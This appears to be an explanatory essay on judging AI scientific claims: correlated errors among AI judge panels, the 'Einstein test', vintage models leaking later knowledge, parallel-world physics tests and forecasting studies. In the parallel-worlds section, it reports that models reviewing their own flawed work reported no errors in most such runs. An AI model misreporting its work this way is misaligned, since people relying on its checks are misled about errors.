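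Counting the labels helps explain this. For each correct label there are 100 random ones, about ten of which are also right by chance, so out of 101 labels the correct digit gets 11 on average and each wrong digit gets ten. In 101 labels, chance differences of four or five can hide that lead of one. In 101,000 labels for similar images, the lead is 1,000 and the chance differences are only about 140.

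With *K* categories, a share *w* of wrong labels, and errors spread evenly over the other categories, the correct label remains the most common as long as

1 − w > w / (K − 1), which is the same as w < (K − 1)/K.

For ten digits, the limit on wrong labels is 90%, and about 89% were wrong in the experiment. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

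The proof does not cover errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the person labelling the digits calls every 7 without a crossbar a 1. Only a small share of all the labels would be wrong, far below 90%, but the learner would never see a correct label for that kind of 7, and more examples would reinforce the mistake. A learner can recover from errors that are spread unevenly, as Rolnick and colleagues found when wrong labels favoured digits that are easy to confuse. But the correct label has to be the most common one for each kind of example.

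If a thousand physicists in 1899 had labelled the claim that energy comes in quanta, probably all of them would have written "false", so a model trained on their labels would have had no correct ones to learn from. A model that already had better information might have resisted some of those labels, as the student models did in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, but no such information existed in 1899. Labels from a panel of AI judges have the same weakness wherever the judges share a mistake.

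### Choosing judges that err differently

One possible remedy is to use models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with small programs that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of program, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

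Their formula shows why the gain is small. If two judges each accept 22% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 11.0% to 9.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each judge accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8%. A more accurate second judge can therefore be a better choice than a less similar one.

A panel of one judge from each of the seven companies was worth 1.9 independent judges in Kohli's test, slightly less than the full panel of nine. The full panel's worth also fell to 1.9 when the models reasoned step by step. The two most similar models were Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. There, the same two product lines had a correlation of only 0.12, while most other pairs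 were near 0.90. With 62 tasks, the true correlation between the two could be as high as 0.36. Still, the contrast suggests that two models can err independently on one kind of task and together on another, so evaluators need to measure the correlation on the kind of question they are judging.

Using a judge with a different design may not prevent shared mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two judges that write no text and return only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. They took 84 of each judge's most confident errors and gave the same items to three recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The language models repeated 96% of the first judge's errors and 86.5% of the second's. If the errors were unrelated, those rates would have been about 50% and 48%. Human raters had disagreed among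 themselves on many of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

Choosing judges by measured differences has worked slightly better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, as a zip program would. Answers with a similar structure compress better together than separately. A control with shuffled characters removed the effects of length and vocabulary. On ten unrelated tests, panels of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because today's models differ so little.

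Evaluators can detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that an evaluator with only unlabelled verdicts cannot distinguish these consistent mistakes from agreement on the truth. The physicists of 1899 would have passed the contradiction test, because they would have accepted that energy is continuous and rejected that it comes in quanta.

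To expose a consistent mistake, a judge needs evidence that does not depend on the shared belief. The X-ray measurements, for example, did not depend on the viscosity of air. For some AI answers, running a program or checking a proof in Lean can provide such evidence. In 1900, Rubens and Kurlbaum's readings provided independent evidence against Wien's law, which physicists who trusted the law could not have provided by giving more opinions.

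## Does rediscovering past science show that a system can be trusted on open questions?

Independent evidence on an open question may take years to arrive, but physicists already have it for many old questions. Researchers can give an AI system a problem from the past, withhold everything learned since, and compare its answer with the one that later evidence supported. If a system could arrive at quanta from the physics of 1899, that might be a reason to take it seriously when it contradicts current physics.

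Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind, known as the Einstein test, in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive something like general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He would consider a system that succeeded to have artificial general intelligence, roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

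### How the test would work

Five researchers set out a fuller protocol in May 2026. The developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and compiles the knowledge that preceded it. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time could not solve, taking care not to highlight facts that seem important only in hindsight.

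The system can also ask for experiments. A team of human assistants supplies any data that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If a requested experiment was beyond the equipment of the time, the system may propose another approach, and the team has to carry it out. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

The committee needs to know the answer both to choose the problem and to grade the result. In 1899 nobody knew that the spectrum of a glowing oven would lead to new physics and that most other puzzles would not. A system given this problem can infer that a solution exists and that the evidence provided is probably enough to find it. If a system produced a theory that superseded general relativity, today's judges would be in the same position as the panel of 1899.

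What a rediscovery shows also depends on the system's cutoff date. Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had his guiding idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907. A system with all the physics up to 1911 could have read about it. It would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and avoid a mistake that led Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann to discard nearly correct equations in 1913. That would be a remarkable achievement, but a system with a 1906 cutoff would also have to come up with the idea.

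### A model trained on text from before 1900

Michael Hla made an early attempt at such a test in 2026. He trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it four problems from the physics that led to quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers described light as coming in definite quantities of energy, or gravity as locally equivalent to acceleration.

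How Hla obtained these answers makes them less impressive. The model tended to explain the observations in classical terms until the last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a modern language model rated highly. Suppose the model mentions separate portions of energy in one answer out of 1,000. The panel of 1899 would have rewarded the other 999, but a judge trained on modern physics can pick out that one and reward it. After enough rounds, the model will give that answer often. Choosing one answer from 1,000 conveys about as much information as answering ten yes-or-no questions.

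The prompts also revealed part of the discovery by listing the assumptions behind the classical explanation, one of which had to be false. A system that picks at random from a list of five assumptions is right 20% of the time and has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The physicists of 1899 had no such list, and hardly any of them would have thought to include the continuity of energy in one.

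Hla himself doubted how much of this was reasoning. His experiment does show that a model can express a new idea in old words after encouragement from a judge who already knows the idea. Nobody could repeat the procedure on an open question, because no judge would know which answers to reward.

Newer models can do the part of the task that Hla's prompts left to his models. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested models on mathematical problems in which the usual answer violates the stated constraints, and several models rejected that answer and found the correct one. But the researchers had supplied the constraints, and how a model would come up with them itself remains an open question.

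### How later knowledge gets in

Hla's model is one of several vintage models, a term that the AI researcher Owain Evans suggested. The largest in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 and tried to filter out anything later (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). An early version still identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and named laws he had signed. The full version also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

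Later knowledge can reach such a model in several ways. Some modern documents carry a wrong date, and some old books have a modern introduction or footnotes. The most accurate programs for turning scanned pages into text are themselves modern AI models, and they sometimes insert modern facts. Older programs avoid this but make so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from their text as from text that people transcribed. Teaching the model to hold a conversation can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude models as judge and conversation partner in this training, and afterward an early version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

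TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, has stricter safeguards. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it to follow instructions using answers that each took almost all their words from a single historical passage. Yet information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had leaked into the model. They traced the leak to library records that date a journal by the year it began, which let later volumes of old journals through the filter.

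Vintage models were also asked about 1,744 historical events. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it adds accurate information to the description in the question, even without the right year.

| Model | Text from before | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1914 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1931 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

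The last column understates the leakage, because these models cannot recall most of their training text. TypewriterLM could describe only about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalls later events in its training text at the same rate, that text covered about 3% of them (0.6 divided by 20.3). The true share could be higher, since a leaked event may appear only once and be harder to recall, or lower, since some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

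A leak of this size hardly matters to a historian studying the language of 1913, but it could ruin an Einstein test. One paragraph about curved space in a later preface might be enough, and such a leak is probably more likely because general relativity is more famous than most events on the list. Developers also measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events. For vintage models, this probability is lower for events after the cutoff, as it should be, but an average over thousands of events can't rule out a single paragraph that reveals the theory.

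### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a powerful modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much easier. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, such as who would win an election, and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the questions had been settled before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably read the answers. The rest were settled after all the training data ended.

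If the models could really forget, they would score equally well on both groups. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics, probably because their training data contains so much about major political events.

The second group of questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in the last three months of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's average Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers were in neither model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21). Its advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from training data that included the answers.

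A judge could not have caught this by reading the models' reasoning. Models trained to reason at length had a larger gap than the others, yet nearly 99% of their written reasoning contained no later facts. A modern model could similarly write a convincing derivation of quanta from the physics of 1899 because its training data included the result.

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. At least 3.8% and 10% of the questions in two published test sets had this kind of flaw. The Einstein test has it by design, because asking for a new theory of gravity in a graded test implies that one exists.

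Letting the system search old documents gives later knowledge another way to leak in. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, although few people elsewhere had heard of it before the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if all the pages were old, the search engine's ranking reflected what people came to care about later. An archive that a historian of physics assembled for an Einstein test could have the same fault.

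### Disguising the history

Testers can try to prevent recall by hiding which discovery a problem comes from. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment in which a language model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two theories reinterpreted the known facts. One pair was Einstein's account of fast-moving bodies and Lorentz's, which keeps the ether. The test used five episodes, three historical and two invented, and guessing would give the right answer 50% of the time. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names. It was right 48% of the time when the researchers replaced every name, and 53% when they also removed the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data.

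| Episode | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or the ether | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or dust that dims distant stars | 67% | 42% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |

The model's accuracy on relativity held up when the names were replaced because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling the episodes rather than judging them. But its accuracy fell even more on the invented episodes, where it had no history to recall, so replacing the names must also have made the problems harder in some other way. The result is a good reason to distrust tests that contain famous names, but it comes from one fairly small model and 12 attempts per historical episode, so it doesn't show that larger models can only recall.

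### Worlds with different laws

A safer way to prevent recall is to invent the physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used everyday language to describe three worlds with imaginary or obsolete physics to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so a body stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The models had to work out the rules, state them precisely and use them to predict what would happen in new situations.

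The models passed in six of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and in none of the 15 in Decay World. In Decay World, they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to the formulas of real physics. When each model then reviewed its own work, it reported no errors in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. A system that makes this kind of mistake on an open question would be biased towards accepted physics without detecting it, much as the panel of 1899 would.

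Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 models on altered versions of published formulas from 118 research problems. The models chose their own simulated experiments. When all 14 could recite the published formula from memory, they recovered the part of the law that came from it 92% of the time, compared with 61% when none could. Knowing the formula made little difference to how often they found the whole altered law, which was only 12% to 13% of cases. GPT-6 found the whole law in 42% of cases overall, and in 39% of those where no model knew the published formula. This is good evidence that GPT-6 can infer a law it has never read.

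The same study found that models have trouble judging their own ideas. One of the weaker models produced up to 20 candidate laws for each problem with real data and then chose one. Going from five candidates to 20 raised the best candidate's score by about five points but the chosen law's score by less than two. When the model chose from groups of five, another candidate was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one 60% of the time.

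The laws of an invented world can't have leaked into a system's training data, and researchers can create as many such worlds as they need. However, these laws contain only ideas that the designers already have. A physicist inventing worlds in 1899 might have changed an exponent or added a term, but would hardly have thought of quanta.

### Whether data can lead to a new theory

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that a discovery like general relativity does not start from data. Before 1915, Newton's theory fitted nearly every measurement. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration. The only known discrepancy was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks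 a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but could not come up with those assumptions itself.

The argument fits general relativity better than it fits quanta, since Planck found his radiation formula only after new measurements had contradicted Wien's law. Data also helped with general relativity. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein abandoned his 1913 version partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit. A contradiction between two theories can also guide a search, even if both fit the measurements. Zahavy accepts that an AI system might notice that a constant speed of light clashes with Newton's absolute time, but he doubts that it would find the right way to resolve the conflict.

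Zahavy proposes giving AI systems realistic simulations of the physical world, because Einstein reached his idea by imagining bodily experiences such as free fall. Balani and Panda agree that language models can't make such leaps, but reply that bodily experience doesn't seem necessary for every leap. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that the limit Zahavy places on language models is still disputed, now that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses. But Zhang points out that such systems work within established theories, so their successes don't refute Zahavy. The recent AI proofs of famous conjectures don't refute him either, because mathematicians had stated the conjectures long before.

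In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) list examples of human and AI discoveries in physics. Under new mathematical frameworks, the entry for AI is a question mark. They also consider a system that makes such a discovery in a form people can't understand. The main difficulty would then be recognising that it had discovered anything.

If Zahavy is right, judges should be more suspicious of revolutionary claims from AI. A system that can't make such leaps will seldom produce a true theory that overturns accepted physics, so most of its theories that seem to do so will be wrong. If he is wrong, the share of true ones could be much higher. The Einstein test could help show whether he is right, provided that nobody gives the system the assumptions.

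### Predicting research results

Testers can avoid much of the leakage by asking about results that appeared after a model's training ended. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into more than 17,000 questions for six models. These tests are still retrospective because the researchers knew the answers, but the models had not read those answers unless their training data ran later than stated. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, the best of the six at identifying the method behind an advance.

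| What GPT-5.4 had to predict | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four methods would lead to an advance | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Whether a described advance would happen | 49.1% correct | 57% by always answering no |
| When it would happen | 9.5 months too late on average | 0 for a perfect forecast |
| Its own plan for achieving the advance | 5.0 out of 10 | 10 for full marks |

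The first question reveals that an advance will happen and includes the right method among the options, much as Hla's prompts included the false assumption. Without options, GPT-5.4 produced plans that were often feasible but seldom resembled what scientists did. It scored 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance.

The poor result on whether an advance would happen is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. The questions may therefore have tested its grasp of small details more than its foresight. Many of the false statements were real findings with one detail changed. In one example about painkillers, the model rejected a true finding because it judged such a specific result unlikely. Doubting precise claims about the future is sensible, but it works badly in a test built from findings that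 researchers went on to publish.

### A discovery whose novelty was in doubt

When nobody has answered a question, later textbooks can't leak, but other sources can. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reports for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that in early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does.

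Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Claude's reported discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude while using it. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

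The dispute is about who found the system. Only laboratory experiments can show what the enzymes do. Still, the two questions are connected. If nothing from Copenhagen reached Claude or the people directing it, then two groups found the same pattern independently, which makes the pattern more likely to be important. If something did reach them, the match is little evidence of that. To know which happened, an outsider would need a record of what the agents read and what instructions people gave them.

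*We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (RAND, 2025) predicted that experts would struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. A judge who only wants to know whether an answer is true can ignore part of that disagreement, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the discovery as evidence that the system's next answer will be true.

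### What a pass would show

Machines have been rediscovering scientific laws for decades. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that looked for constant ratios and products in tables of numbers. Given each planet's distance from the Sun (D, in units of the Earth's distance) and the length of its year (P, in Earth years), such a program can find that D³/P² is always about 1. For Jupiter it is 5.20³/11.86², or 1.00. But a person had already decided that distance and time were the quantities to compare. King credits the first new discoveries by a machine to Adam, a robot that proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in the laboratory. People believed Adam's results because of those experiments, without needing a record of rediscoveries.

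A clean pass on the Einstein test would be much more impressive than anything BACON did. It would show that a system can find a true revolutionary theory when there is one to find, but not how often the system proposes a new theory when none is needed. Suppose a system rediscovers 80% of past breakthroughs but also proposes a new theory for half of the puzzles that the old theory could explain. If the old theory is at fault in one open puzzle out of 50, only about 3% of the system's new theories will be right. If the system proposed a new theory for just 1% of the puzzles that the old theory could explain, 62% would be right.

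Testers can measure this only if they include puzzles with ordinary answers. The orbits of Uranus and Mercury would make a good pair, since a system that proposed a new theory of gravity for both would be right only about Mercury. N-rays and Miller's ether measurements would also be useful, because the right response to both was to suspect the observations.

### What a failure would show

If one of today's vintage models failed to rediscover something like general relativity, that would show very little, because these models are so weak. TypewriterLM answered 43% of the easier questions on a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would give about 25%. talkie answered 56%, while a modern model less than a third of its size answered 77%. Levine and colleagues also gave models trained on pre-1931 text examples of computer code, and the only correct programs the models wrote were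 simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

There may not be enough old text to build a much better vintage model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The models that people want to trust on open questions are far more capable, but they were trained on modern text and so can't be tested cleanly. Even if a future vintage model passed, the result would be direct evidence only about that model, because a modern system could have learned different habits from different text.

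A failure by a strong system would be more informative, but the system could still be a useful source of answers. Nearly every physicist of 1899 would also have failed to find quanta, yet they were reliable on most questions in physics.

### What a record of new successes would show

A record of correct answers to questions that were open at the time is better evidence than rediscovery, because it doesn't depend on a simulated past. A system that is right only 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 independent answers in a row right. But the record has to include the failures. OpenAI's 372 results, for example, came from about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them.

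The answers also have to be independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who guesses the winner of an election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. Half the time, the forecaster will look brilliant on dozens of questions, although only one guess was right. A system could build a similar record in physics by guessing that one theory is correct and deriving 50 predictions from it.

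A judge would benefit most from a record of how often the system was right when it contradicted accepted knowledge. Suppose 100 such claims have been settled and ten were right. The system's true success rate on these claims is then probably between 6% and 17%. At a rate of 10%, a claim that passed the careful review in the earlier example would have a 64% chance of being true, compared with 7% at the base rate of 0.5%. A panel with this record in 1899 would have had good reason to fund measurements at longer wavelengths, even if it still thought quanta were absurd.
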